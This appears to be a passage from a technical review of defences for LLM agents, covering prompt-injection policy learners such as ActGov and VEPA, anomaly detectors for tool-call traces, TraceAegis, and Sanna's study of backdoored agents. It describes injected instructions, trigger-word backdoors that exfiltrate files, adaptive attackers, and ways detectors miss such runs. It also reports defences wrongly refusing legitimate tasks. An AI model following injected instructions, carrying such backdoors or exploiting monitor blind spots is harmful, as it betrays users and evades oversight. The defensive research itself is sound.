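*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. It gives a language model specifications of the agent's tools, traces of benign tasks, and records of successful attacks. The benign traces reveal overly strict rules, and the attacks reveal missing ones.

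The rules apply to a short record of each proposed tool call. Software fills in some fields directly, such as whether the call sends data outside. A language model fills in others by choosing from a fixed list. For example, it may classify an email address as explicitly given by the user or as coming from untrusted content.

The model drafts rules over these fields. A logic solver called Z3 then tests the draft against safety assertions that people have set in advance, such as "no email goes to an address from untrusted content". For each assertion it searches for a record r and a decision v that satisfy

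Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

For each assertion, the solver looks for a possible record on which the rules' decision would break it. If it finds one, the model has to revise the rules. The draft passes when the solver finds no such record for any assertion. An administrator reviews the final rules, and ActGov then freezes them and checks every tool call against them before the call runs.

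This is a strong check because the solver covers every possible record, not just the ones in the tests. But it checks only the assertions that somebody wrote, so the shop's agent could go on making late refunds if nobody added the 30-day limit. The solver also can't prove that a record is accurate. If the language model mistakes an attacker's address for one the customer supplied, the rules will work as written and approve the incorrect record.

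ActGov instructs the model to base permissions only on trusted, clean tasks, and to use evidence from attacks only to restrict what the agent can do. Somebody therefore has to decide which traces are clean before the model uses them. The shop, for example, would have to remove the late refunds.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two collections of simulated office, banking and similar tasks. AgentDojo has 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attack. AgentDyn has 560 and is harder for rule-based defences, because the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The researchers built the rules from half of the cases, with ten rounds of revision and human review, and tested them on the other half.

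With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, ActGov cut successful attacks on AgentDyn from 8.6% to 0.7%, or from 24 to two of the 280 pairs in the test half. Completion of ordinary tasks, with no attack present, fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell from 6.1% to zero and ordinary completion from 87.8% to 75.5%. With Progent, an earlier system that restricts tool calls, the agent completed 81.6% of ordinary tasks on AgentDojo and 0.8% of attacks succeeded, but it completed only 21.7% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn.

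The rules did much worse on unfamiliar work. When the researchers applied rules built on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of its ordinary tasks, too few for a business to keep using the system. Even the 60.0% may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers split pairs of tasks and attacks, so the same user task could appear in both halves with different attacks.

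Human review may also matter a great deal. In automated runs with five rounds, no reviewer and half of the training data, agents completed 53.3% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks when the best model wrote the rules, and 31.7% and 28.3% when two other models did. Attacks still succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases. The researchers changed the number of rounds, the data and the review together, so the drop in completion does not show how much the reviewer contributed. The differences between models show that weaker policy writers mainly produce rules that are too strict, which block users' ordinary tasks.

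#### VEPA

*VEPA* starts with no rules and adds them while the agent is in use. A language model converts each agent action into an event with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field takes its value from a fixed vocabulary. A typical rule blocks any event in which the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation.

After each batch of events, the system receives labels showing whether some of the events (half of them in the main tests) should have been allowed or refused. It sorts the labelled events into those the current rules handled correctly and those they got wrong or left undecided. A language model then proposes changes, such as adding a rule, deleting one or splitting one that is too broad.

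A deterministic program rejects any candidate policy that has malformed rules or in which one rule could allow an event that another forbids. For instance, "allow emails to couriers" would conflict with the rule on confidential data if a courier is outside the organisation and an email could contain confidential data. The program sends the conflicting pair back to the model so the model can avoid the same mistake.

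The system then replays the labelled events and scores each candidate update on how well it repairs past errors and how well it preserves past successes. It chooses the candidate whose lower score is highest. If one candidate scores 0.9 for repairs and 0.6 for preservation, and another scores 0.75 and 0.8, the system chooses the second because its lower score is 0.75 rather than 0.6. The system may therefore accept an update that breaks some decisions the old rules got right. In a test on a mixture of all the data, 3.8% of previously correct decisions became wrong, compared with 8.5% for LiSA, a rival system that stores its lessons in ordinary language.

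The system also estimates a new rule's error rate from the labelled events that the rule covers, and activates the rule only when the median estimate is at most 5%. With no contradicting cases and s supporting ones, the median is 1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1)). This is 5.2% for 12 supporting cases and 4.8% for 13, so a rule needs at least 13. One contradicting case raises the requirement to about 32 supporting cases, and two raise it to about 51.

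Thirteen cases is a fairly low threshold. Under the same statistical model, a rule with 13 supporting cases and no contradictions still has a 49% chance of an error rate above 5%. The researchers chose the median so that the policy could grow quickly from few labels. They acknowledge that the cases that inspired a rule may count again as evidence for it, which makes the estimate too optimistic. The shop could avoid this by counting only cases that arrive after the model has written the rule.

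The tests used 3,293 examples from three collections of recorded runs. The researchers measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system wrongly allows or refuses an action. On the mixed data, VEPA scored about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.79 for RIPPER, a conventional rule-learning program from 1995. With 10% of the revealed labels deliberately reversed, VEPA scored about 0.81.

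These scores count only the events that VEPA's active rules decided. By the end of the separate tests, the rules covered between 80% and 89% of new events, and the rest would go to a language model or a person. No agent was running live, so the tests measured how often the rules agreed with the labels, but not how often attacks succeeded or tasks were completed. A wrong refusal halfway through a customer's refund might make the whole task fail.

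The deterministic check guarantees that the rules are consistent, but they can still be wrong. For example, a policy that refused every refund would be consistent. The check still appears to be useful, since removing it lowered F1 by 0.13 in a test that counted undecided events as errors. The event vocabulary also limits which rules can be learned. If the events have no field for the delivery date or the age of an order, feedback cannot produce a rule on late refunds.

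#### Self-Evolving Defense

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) learns policies from attacks that succeed against the agent. After each run, a language model judge reads the whole trace and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If it did, the judge writes a diagnosis, which the system turns into one or more policies. Each policy describes the weakness, the situations in which the policy applies, the warning signs and the right response.

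Before storing a new policy, the system compares it with similar existing ones. It may merge the new policy with one of them, add it separately, or group related policies under a more general one. For the next task, it selects up to three relevant policies, along with the general ones above them, and inserts their text into the agent's instructions.

Policies go from the judge to the library without passing through a solver or conflict checker. In the experiments, the judge used the same underlying model as the agent, in a separate call, so the two might share blind spots. A stored policy is also closer to advice than to a permission rule, because its effect depends on how the agent's model interprets it and whether the model follows it. In one group of tests, both this system and the rival defences also had a guard that could block unsafe tool calls.

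The results are nevertheless impressive. The table compares them with ActGov's on the two collections that both groups used. In each cell, the first number is for the agent without the defence and the second is for the agent with it.

| System and agent model | Collection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% | 83.9% → 71.3% |
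| ActGov, DeepSeek-v4-pro | AgentDyn | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% | 72.9% → 51.1% |
| Self-Evolving Defense, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AgentDojo | 49.0% → 0.4% | 89.7% → 89.7% | 44.4% → 87.9% |
| Self-Evolving Defense, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AgentDyn | 33.0% → 0.5% | 73.3% → 73.3% | 49.1% → 69.3% |

The systems can't be fairly ranked from this table because attacks succeeded at very different rates before any defence was added. Almost half of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 6.1% in the ActGov tests. An agent that often follows an attacker's instructions probably abandons many of its own tasks, so a defence can help it complete more of them. DeepSeek-v4-pro already completed 83.9% of its tasks under attack without ActGov, so ActGov could recover few tasks but could disrupt many by mistakenly blocking legitimate actions.

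ActGov's rules were fixed before the test, whereas Self-Evolving Defense started each collection with an empty library and learned as it went, so a successful early attack could help it resist similar attacks later. This is a fair test of a system that is meant to adapt, but the early attacks still harm their victims. The researchers acknowledge that the method may be less effective against attacks that differ substantially from earlier failures.

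Some attackers adapt too. In one test, an automated attacker rewrote its harmful requests based on the agent's replies. It succeeded in 98% of cases against the undefended agent and 17.8% against Self-Evolving Defense. Reminding the agent of earlier successful attacks reduced the rate to 42.3%. Turning those attacks into policies reduced it to 28.1%, and grouping the policies accounted for the rest of the reduction. This suggests that the general rules add protection beyond a memory of individual cases.

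On simulated customer-management software, the success rate of attacks hidden in the agent's data fell from 86.7% to 21.5%. That is a large improvement, but an agent that follows about one in five hidden instructions is not ready to handle customer records unsupervised.

The judge can also mark legitimate runs as harmful. Le and colleagues found that this happened with some tasks involving steps that look harmful out of context, such as paying an investigator through a website on the Tor anonymity network. The system then wrote policies against these runs, which blocked similar legitimate tasks. Completion on one set of benign tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. When the researchers instead froze a library that the system had learned from harmful tasks and applied it to benign ones, completion fell by 2.2 percentage points, but the agent refused 5.1% of the tasks, up from none.

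## Scoring departures from a learned baseline

An anomaly score is a matter of degree, unlike a permission rule, which either covers an action or doesn't. A reviewer can therefore start with the most unusual runs. The score depends on the features and on how the detector measures distance from normal.

### Transition probabilities

A simple baseline for the order of calls is a table of transition probabilities. For each tool, the shop counts which tool the agent called next and converts the counts to shares. Suppose that after looking up an order, the refund agent read the rules 90% of the time and went straight to a refund 8% of the time. After reading the rules, it issued a refund 95% of the time. After a refund, it sent an email 98% of the time and issued another refund 2% of the time.

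To find how likely a run is, multiply the probabilities of its transitions. For the kettle run, that gives 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.84. Since the product becomes tiny for long runs, detectors usually add up negative logarithms instead:

score = −Σ ln P(next call | previous call)

This is the negative log-likelihood, and a higher value means a less likely run.

| Run | Transition probabilities | Score |
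|---|---|---|
| look up, read rules, refund, email | 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.11 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.18 |
| look up, refund, refund, email | 0.08, 0.02, 0.98 | 2.53 + 3.91 + 0.02 = 6.46 |

The second run deserves a look, although the customer may simply have returned two lamps.

Long runs score higher just because they have more transitions. Dividing the score by the number of transitions corrects for this, but it can hide a problem. If the same two unusual transitions occurred among 98 ordinary ones that each had a probability of 0.95, the average would be only 0.11, not far above the kettle run's 0.06. Detectors can instead score a short window of recent events.

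In *Probabilistic Techniques for Intrusion Detection Based on Computer Audit Data*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2001) learned transition probabilities from 1,613 normal events on a Unix machine, then tested the baseline on 1,406 other normal events and 1,225 events from simulated intrusions. They used a window of 15 events. Single events were not enough to detect the intrusions. Recent counts of each event type worked well, and transition probabilities worked slightly better.

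That is modest support for recording order, but the test was easier because the normal events came from one machine and the intrusions from another, with no normal activity mixed in. Ye and colleagues warn that a model of single transitions may do worse when an intrusion happens among normal activity, as it usually would.

A transition that never appears in the log has a probability of zero, which would make the score infinite. Ye and colleagues replaced zero with a very small probability, and its size determines how much a new transition adds to the score. If the shop uses one in a million, a new transition adds 13.8, more than twice the total for the double refund. If it uses one in a thousand, the transition adds 6.9.

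DuMouchel (1999), in *Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities*, takes the size of the log into account. The estimated probability that command k follows command j is

(Nⱼₖ + ν qₖ) ÷ (Nⱼ + ν)

Here Nⱼₖ is how often k followed j, Nⱼ is how often any command followed j, and qₖ is k's overall share of commands. The weight ν determines how far the estimate moves from the observed transitions towards that overall share. DuMouchel calculates ν from the data, and ν is large when the previous command does little to predict the next.

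Suppose reading the rules makes up a quarter of all calls, ν is 4, and the agent has never read the rules straight after a refund. After 10,000 refunds, the estimate is 1/10,004, so the first such transition would add 9.2 to the score. After only 46 refunds, the estimate is 1/50 and the same transition would add 3.9. The smaller addition is sensible because 46 refunds are weak evidence that the agent never makes this transition.

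A table of tool names still ignores the size of a refund. The shop could give large refunds their own row, but every extra row leaves fewer examples in each. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies transition models to language-model agents and builds the rows from details such as the tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. It also tests whether the next step depends only on the last one. An agent that must remember an instruction from ten calls earlier could fail that test.

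### Whose behaviour forms the baseline

DuMouchel's detector used a separate baseline for each user. For each command, it compared the probability under a general model of all users with the probability under the account owner's profile. It scored a block of 100 commands by summing the logarithms of the ratios between these two probabilities.

In the shop, an agent's second refund in a row might have a probability of 0.02 in its own profile and 0.25 in a general model of the shop's agents. That refund would add ln(0.25/0.02) = 2.5 to the score. A call with a probability of 0.02 in the agent's profile and 0.005 in the general model would lower the score by 1.4. A rare call therefore raises the score only if it is more probable in the general model than in the agent's own profile.

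To simulate intrusions, DuMouchel inserted blocks of commands from some users into the records of others. The detector caught about 78% of these blocks and raised a false alarm on about 6.6% of normal ones. The simulated intruders were colleagues doing their own work, so the test showed that people at the same institution use computers differently. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed might behave more like the account's owner.

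DuMouchel also set a separate alarm threshold for each user, because some people's normal work scores higher than others'. He had few blocks from which to estimate each user's typical score, so he moved the estimate halfway towards the average for all users, then added a fixed margin. *A Hybrid High-order Markov Chain Model for Computer Intrusion Detection* (1999) also compares a user's commands with the estimated habits of that user and others, but its model uses more of the command history than the previous command alone.

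A company with agents has to make a similar choice. A baseline per agent suits the refund agent, which does only one job, but the office assistant serves several people. The bookkeeper might have it read 300 orders at the end of each month, while the web editor never needs any. Against a single baseline for the assistant, reading 300 orders would look fairly normal even if the request came from the web editor's account. A baseline per user would flag the request, if the log records whom the agent was acting for. However, someone who uses the assistant five times a month leaves little data to learn from.

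A peer-group baseline compares an agent or user with others that do similar work. Suppose the shop has five refund agents that each read about 100 records a day, and the day after a kettle recall each reads about 300. All five have departed from their own baselines, but none is unusual among its peers. If one agent reads 300 while the others stay at 100, it is unusual on both measures. A newly installed agent can also be compared with the group before it has a log of its own.

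But the five agents probably use the same model and the same instructions. If an update makes them all stop reading the refund rules, comparing them with each other will not reveal the sudden change, but comparing each agent with its own baseline should. The shop also has to choose the peers carefully, because an agent that handles wholesale returns might always look suspicious in a group of agents that handle returns of single kettles.

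### Isolation forests

Transition tables handle the order of calls, but a detector may also need to combine features such as the refund amount, the number of records read and the time taken. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) describes one way to do this, which is to measure how easily random cuts separate a run from the others.

The program takes a sample of runs, picks a feature at random, then picks a random value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample. It splits the runs at that value and repeats the process within each part until every run is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. Suppose one run in the sample read 900 customer records and the rest read between one and three. A random cut on this feature falls between 3 and 900 with probability 897/899, so a single cut will almost certainly isolate the unusual run.

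The program builds many such trees and averages the number of cuts, h, that a run passes through. The score is

2^(−h/c)

where c is the average expected for a sample of that size. The usual sample of 256 runs gives c = 10.2. A run that takes four cuts to isolate scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

This works best when the sample contains some anomalies. If the shop learns only from normal runs, every cut on this feature falls between one and three records. A new run that reads 900 records then follows the same path through the trees as an otherwise identical run that reads three, so the two get the same score. To catch such runs, the shop could also set an ordinary limit on the number of records.

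Each cut also uses only one feature. A $400 refund and a $38 order are each normal in the shop, but a $400 refund on a $38 order is not. The forest may need several cuts to separate such a run. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, call the isolation forest arguably the most popular anomaly detector of recent years, but criticise its reliance on single-feature cuts. For refunds, an easy remedy is to add the ratio of the refund to the order's price as a feature.

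### Support vector data description

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, instead draw a boundary around the normal runs. The method, SVDD for short, treats each run's features as coordinates and looks for the smallest sphere that holds most of the points. It chooses a centre a, a radius R and an allowance ξᵢ for each run xᵢ, called slack, to

minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

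The first term keeps the sphere small. The second penalises normal runs that fall outside it, and the shop sets the weight of that penalty with C. A new run is anomalous if its squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and the excess can serve as its score.

With a single feature, the sphere is a range. Suppose 99 normal runs have between four and six tool calls and one other run has 12. A range from 4 to 12 has its centre at 8 and a radius of 4, so its objective value is 4² = 16. A range from 4 to 6 has its centre at 5 and a radius of 1. The long run is 7 from that centre, so its slack is 7² − 1² = 48 and the objective value is 1 + 48C. With C = 0.1, the smaller range has the lower value, 5.8. With C = 1, its value rises to 49, so the larger range is better and 12 calls count as normal.

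Pauwels and Ambekar (2011), in *One Class Classification for Anomaly Detection*, argue that slack has no clear geometric meaning. In the example, the long run is six calls beyond the edge of the small range, but its slack is 48. Pauwels and Ambekar propose a different definition of slack that is less sensitive to outliers and gives tighter boundaries.

The shop also has to rescale the features first. If one feature is the refund in dollars and another is the number of calls, a $100 difference will outweigh five extra calls. Normal runs may also form several groups, such as quick refunds for one item and long exchanges about a whole order. The first formulation Chang, Lee and Lin give maps the features into a higher-dimensional space, where a sphere can correspond to an irregular shape, or to separate patches, in the original feature space.

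### IBM's comparison on two agent systems

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), mostly from IBM Research, tested both methods on agents in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*. They wanted to find runs that go wrong without an obvious error message. One of their two systems answers stock market questions using three agents and nine tools, and the other researches and writes documents using nine agents and six tools.

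To get varied traces, the researchers changed the users' requests, the language model and the quality of the agents' instructions. They calculated 16 features for each trace, covering the text the models processed, the time taken, the path through agents and tools, the prompts and the model versions.

In this study, the researchers trained isolation forests and SVDD as one-class detectors, using only normal runs. They compared these with supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples of both normal and anomalous runs. The best supervised method was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The researchers also tried K-means, which groups unlabelled runs and treats small or sparse groups as anomalous.

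The table gives each detector's accuracy, the share of all runs it classified correctly, and the number of normal runs it wrongly flagged. The second figure follows from the precision and recall in the paper. (Precision is the share of flagged runs that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous runs that the detector flags.)

| Detector | Stock market: accuracy | Normal runs flagged, of 271 | Research and writing: accuracy | Normal runs flagged, of 49 |
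|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 98.0% | 1 | 94.8% | 6 |
| SVDD | 96.5% | 9 | 89.6% | 12 |
| Isolation forest | 89.1% | 63 | 88.9% | 8 |
| K-means | 85.3% | 84 | 83.0% | 7 |

SVDD came fairly close to XGBoost in accuracy without training on any anomalous runs, which is encouraging because labelling runs takes a lot of work. But it flagged 12 of the 49 normal runs on the research system, or nearly a quarter. The researchers also tuned the detectors on a separate validation set. If they used its labels, as is usual, the one-class results depended on some labelled anomalies.

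The definition of an anomaly is a more serious problem. The researchers labelled a run anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert had set for that request, or used any agent or tool more than once. The last criterion would label a run anomalous if an assistant fetched two share prices to compare two companies, or if a refund agent looked up a second order because the customer had mistyped the first number.

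The most influential features included the number of tool calls, the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. A run with more total steps than distinct steps has repeated something, which is close to the labelling rule. The high accuracy therefore partly reflects how well the detectors recovered that rule from the features, and is much weaker evidence that they can recognise behaviour a company would want to stop.

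Anomalies were also the majority, at 2,921 of the stock market runs and 573 of the 894 research runs. A detector that flagged everything would have been right on 62% of the first test set and 64% of the second. Attacks or anomalies made up an even larger share of the data in other evaluations, reaching 86.3% in one test set listed in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026). In a working system most runs are presumably fine, so even a low false-positive rate could mean that most alerts are false.

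Pathak and colleagues report 4,275 traces in the stock market dataset, but their counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous traces add up to 4,725. Multiplying the 525 requests by the three sets of instructions and three models they used also gives 4,725, so two digits were probably swapped. The error doesn't affect the results, since the test set was 15% of 4,725.

SVDD missed 16 of the 438 anomalies in the stock market test, and XGBoost missed 13 of those 16. Most of the missed runs were short and had drifted slightly from the expected path without repeating a step or producing an error, so their features looked normal. A comparable refund run would use each of the four tools once, in the usual order, but read the rules for the wrong type of product, and its counts and timings could all stay the same.

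The researchers suggest that many errors came from runs so ambiguous that people disagreed about them too. As evidence, they say that XGBoost and SVDD outperformed the agreement between their two annotators, which was 97.6% for the stock market runs and 80.6% for the others. But SVDD's accuracy of 96.5% is below 97.6%, and the agreement figures are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, so they can't be compared directly with accuracy.

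Another way to get labels is to create faults deliberately. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs, altered one step in each, and had a language model continue from there. This produced 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous, and the first error in each anomalous run was known. When people checked 500 examples, they agreed with 96.2% of the categories and 94.5% of the error locations. A model trained on these runs can identify the step where a run went wrong, so the agent can go back and retry from there. But it learns the kinds of fault the researchers inserted, whereas a one-class detector might flag a kind nobody had thought of.

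### Checking order and meaning with TraceAegis

A detector that only counts and times calls would miss the wrong refund rules. To catch them, it would also have to compare the calls' contents. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore and the technology company Ant Group, describes a system that does this with the help of a language model. The system uses only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, all of which a gateway can record.

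Their main example is an agent that directs patients to clinics. It fetches a list of recognised symptoms, asks a second tool which departments fit the patient's symptoms, then gets a checklist from each of those departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might be sent to orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. A detector that memorised whole sequences would treat the two orders as different behaviours.

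TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels, starting with each tool's earliest position in any normal trace. Orthopaedics and psychiatry each come third in one trace and fourth in the other, so both go on the third level. When a tool moves to an earlier level, the program adjusts the other tools in every trace that contains it, and continues until nothing changes.

The program then splits each trace into units with one tool from each level. The patient's trace becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one ending in psychiatry. The agent can consult 18 clinics in 262,143 possible combinations, even ignoring order, but 18 units cover them all.

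Next, a language model works out the conditions for each unit. From one trace it might extract "knee pain leads to orthopaedics" and from another "arm pain leads to orthopaedics", then combine them into a rule that accepts either symptom. The model is instructed to keep conditions that appear in most examples and remove outliers. A rare but legitimate reason for a visit could therefore disappear from the rule, while a common mistake would stay.

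TraceAegis checks a new run in two stages. If any of the run's units is missing from the baseline, TraceAegis labels the run structurally anomalous. Otherwise, the language model compares the conditions in the run with those in the rule and flags the run if they don't match. A run that refers a patient with back pain to psychiatry would pass the first check and should fail the second.

The comparison is fairly lenient. One similar item is enough for a set of conditions to match, and the model may ignore extra items that don't affect the main behaviour. This allows for normal variation, such as a patient who mentions an unrelated symptom, but it could let through a harmful extra detail if the model judged it irrelevant. The comparison produces only a verdict with a short explanation, so the company has no graded score or threshold to adjust.

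Liu and colleagues tested the system on the clinic agent and on one that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had new, malicious sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with the wrong meaning, such as one that sent a request for a supplier audit to the equipment division.

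The table compares each language model working alone with the same model inside TraceAegis. The measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Language model | Clinic agent: alone → TraceAegis | Purchasing agent: alone → TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.666 → 0.814 | 0.512 → 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 → 0.948 | 0.648 → 0.936 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-001 | 0.670 → 0.897 | 0.543 → 0.922 |
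| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.843 → 0.942 | 0.846 → 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 → 0.965 | 0.842 → 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved F1 with every model. The gain was especially large for GPT-OSS-120B on purchasing anomalies in which the sequence was familiar but the meaning was wrong. The model found 13 of these 150 anomalies alone and 130 with TraceAegis. But the paper includes only the instructions for TraceAegis, not those for the models working alone. If those models had no examples of normal runs, some of the gain may come simply from showing the model how the clinic or company usually works.

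The higher F1 could also come with more false alarms. On the clinic agent, GPT-OSS-120B missed 67 of the 300 anomalies on its own and nine with TraceAegis, but the published figures imply that false alarms rose from six to 23 among 300 normal runs. With Gemma, the smallest model, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 65 of the 300 normal purchasing runs. A company would need to know how much a missed anomaly costs compared with an interrupted purchase before deciding which system was better.

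The researchers also removed parts of TraceAegis to see how much each contributed. Without the language model's conditions, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.892 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.965 to 0.908 with DeepSeek-V3. Without the levels, it fell to 0.499 and 0.756. Both scores are lower than either model had achieved alone on the clinic agent, so a badly organised baseline can evidently be worse than none. The rules had become muddled. One, for example, mixed visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, and one of its conditions left out oncology.

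In another test, an internal team attacked a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The agent normally gathers context, prepares it, analyses code, checks the running program and writes a report. In one attack, hidden instructions in a file from a public code repository made the agent write the report before checking the program. In a second, the team replaced an ordinary link with a script that opened an outside connection.

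TraceAegis found 132 of the 140 path anomalies the team created. Liu and colleagues call this 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, and they don't report the number of false alarms. The agent also follows a nearly fixed sequence, and recovered levels should be most useful for that kind of work. The test shows that the method can catch realistic attacks on such an agent, but a company would still have to find out how often the method interrupts normal work.

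TraceAegis builds its own rules, so nobody has to hand-write the labelled templates that *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) says it needs for each scenario. It does need a set of traces known to be normal for each agent, and it is quite sensitive to mistakes in that set.

This sensitivity conflicts with Liu and colleagues' stated principle that new data can add or confirm relationships between tools but never invalidate one already found. Suppose TraceAegis learns from refund runs in which the agent always does a lookup, reads the rules, issues the refund and sends an email, in that order. It puts the tools on four levels, with reading the rules directly above issuing the refund. If the log then gains one run in which the agent issued the refund before reading the rules, both tools end up on the second level and the earlier relationship is lost.

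One careless run in the baseline would remove the evidence that reading the rules comes first, so TraceAegis would split a normal run into "look up, read rules, email" and "look up, refund, email". An agent that skipped the rules completely would match the second unit and pass the structural check.

The principle also causes trouble when the shop changes its procedures. If the manager decides in June that a person must approve every refund, the old direct route should stop counting as normal, but a baseline that only accumulates relationships would keep it. DuMouchel's method reduces the weight of old evidence by giving each count a half-life, measured in commands. With a half-life of 1,000, a transition from 3,000 commands ago carries an eighth of its original weight. A short half-life could also erase legitimate yearly tasks from the baseline.

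## Whether detectors still work when the model or task changes

A half-life gradually reduces the weight of old behaviour in a baseline, but the shop could replace its refund agent's model overnight. Researchers usually test a detector on runs from the same agent and the same kinds of task as its training runs. A high score then shows that the detector can separate good runs from bad ones under those conditions. The score may also depend on incidental factors, such as the speed of a provider's servers that month or the length of the failed runs.

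### Training on one model and testing on another

In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 traces from agents built on six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The agents worked on 100 tasks, such as web research and fixing code. In half of the traces the agent had a backdoor, a hidden weakness that makes it misbehave when particular words or files appear. One kind was a few malicious examples in the agent's instructions, which led it to gather files when a request contained a word such as "confidential". The other was a doctored tool that copied whatever the agent read to a simulated outside address.

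Sanna converted each trace into 51 features covering tool use, step order, data volumes and timing. For each model, Sanna trained a random forest (many decision trees that vote) on 160 traces, then tested it on about 40 new traces from each of the six models.

The detectors were right 92.7% of the time on average when tested on the model they had trained on, but 49.2% of the time on the other five models. Half the traces were normal, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 50%. The best result for a detector trained on one model and tested on another was 54.0%.

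When Sanna trained one detector on traces from all six models and added the model's identity as a 52nd feature, accuracy returned to 90.6%. Without that feature, the detector reached 89.8%, a difference of roughly two traces out of about 240 in the test set, so nearly all of the improvement came from having examples of every model. Letting the six separate detectors vote gave only 62.8%, because for any trace, five of the six had been trained on a different model.

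### Why timing did not transfer

Sanna mainly blames the timing features. Sanna measured how much each feature varies between models by dividing its standard deviation across the six models by its mean. The ratio was at least 0.8 for five of the ten timing features, but for none of the 15 features that describe the order of steps.

Suppose one model normally takes two seconds per step, and five when a doctored tool is copying data. A detector trained on that model might flag any run slower than 3.5 seconds per step. If a second model always takes eight seconds, the detector will flag all of its runs. If a third model always takes one second, the detector will flag none. In both cases, it will be right half the time on a test with equal numbers of good and bad runs, which is about what Sanna found.

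This explanation is plausible, but Sanna doesn't report a detector trained without the timing features, which would have tested it directly. Removing them might not be enough. A feature can be stable across models because it hardly ever changes, and then it can't separate good runs from bad ones. Sanna found that the stable features for the order of steps were too weak to separate them on their own.

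Sanna reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models on different providers' computers, so the timing differences may partly reflect hardware, network delays and server load rather than the models themselves. If so, moving the same model to a faster server could make the shop's detector less accurate.

The 92.7% also calls for some caution because the detectors were supervised, and each learned from about 80 backdoored traces of the same two kinds as in the test. A company rarely has 80 recorded attacks on its own agent. Sanna also kept a backdoored trace only if at least two features lay more than one standard deviation from the normal average. This excludes attacks that don't affect the features, although the criterion is weak, since a normal run with 51 features would usually meet it too.

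The Llama 4 detector made no mistakes on its test traces, which is hard to explain because even the most useful single feature for each model separated good from bad traces by only 0.18 to 0.33 standard deviations. Many weak signals can add up, as Sanna suggests, but somebody should replicate this perfect score before relying on it. The failure to transfer is more convincing because it appeared in all 30 pairs of different models.

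### Five models, five patterns of error

Detectors have trouble with a new model partly because each model makes different mistakes. In *MAADBENCH*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 200 puzzle rooms, based on escape rooms. In each room, a team of agents has to find the real clue among fakes, solve it, find the right instrument, such as a thermometer, and add the clue's answer to the instrument's reading. The software that generates each room also generates the correct result of every action, so it can label each action right or wrong without a human annotator. Producing the 5,200 traces cost $394 in model fees.

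An anomaly in this benchmark is a wrong action, such as picking a fake clue or getting a sum wrong. Nobody attacked the agents, so the results are about detecting mistakes and may not carry over to detecting misuse.

| Model | Wrong actions, all kinds | Wrong choice of next puzzle | Wrong choice of clue | Share of errors in puzzles the agents still solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 9.0% |
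| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.8% | 34.4% | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 29.1% | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.6% | 0% | 53.8% | 30.4% |

A company that upgraded from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 would see fewer errors overall but more errors in choosing the next puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 never chose the wrong puzzle, but it failed in more than half of its attempts to pick a clue. According to the paper, all of those failures were formatting errors, such as output that the next program couldn't read. A detector that looked for broken formatting would therefore do well on DeepSeek-R1's clue choices but find far fewer errors in Claude Opus 4.8's.

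The last column shows that between 7.7% and 30.4% of errors occurred in puzzles that the agents solved anyway, so checking only the outcome isn't enough. Some were harmless, but others did damage later. In the hardest rooms, solving one puzzle can lock an instrument that another puzzle needs, so the agents may solve the first puzzle and make the room impossible to finish.

### What 25 detectors scored

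Ma and colleagues then tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 labelled actions, of which 19.68% were wrong. The table groups the methods by the training data available to them.

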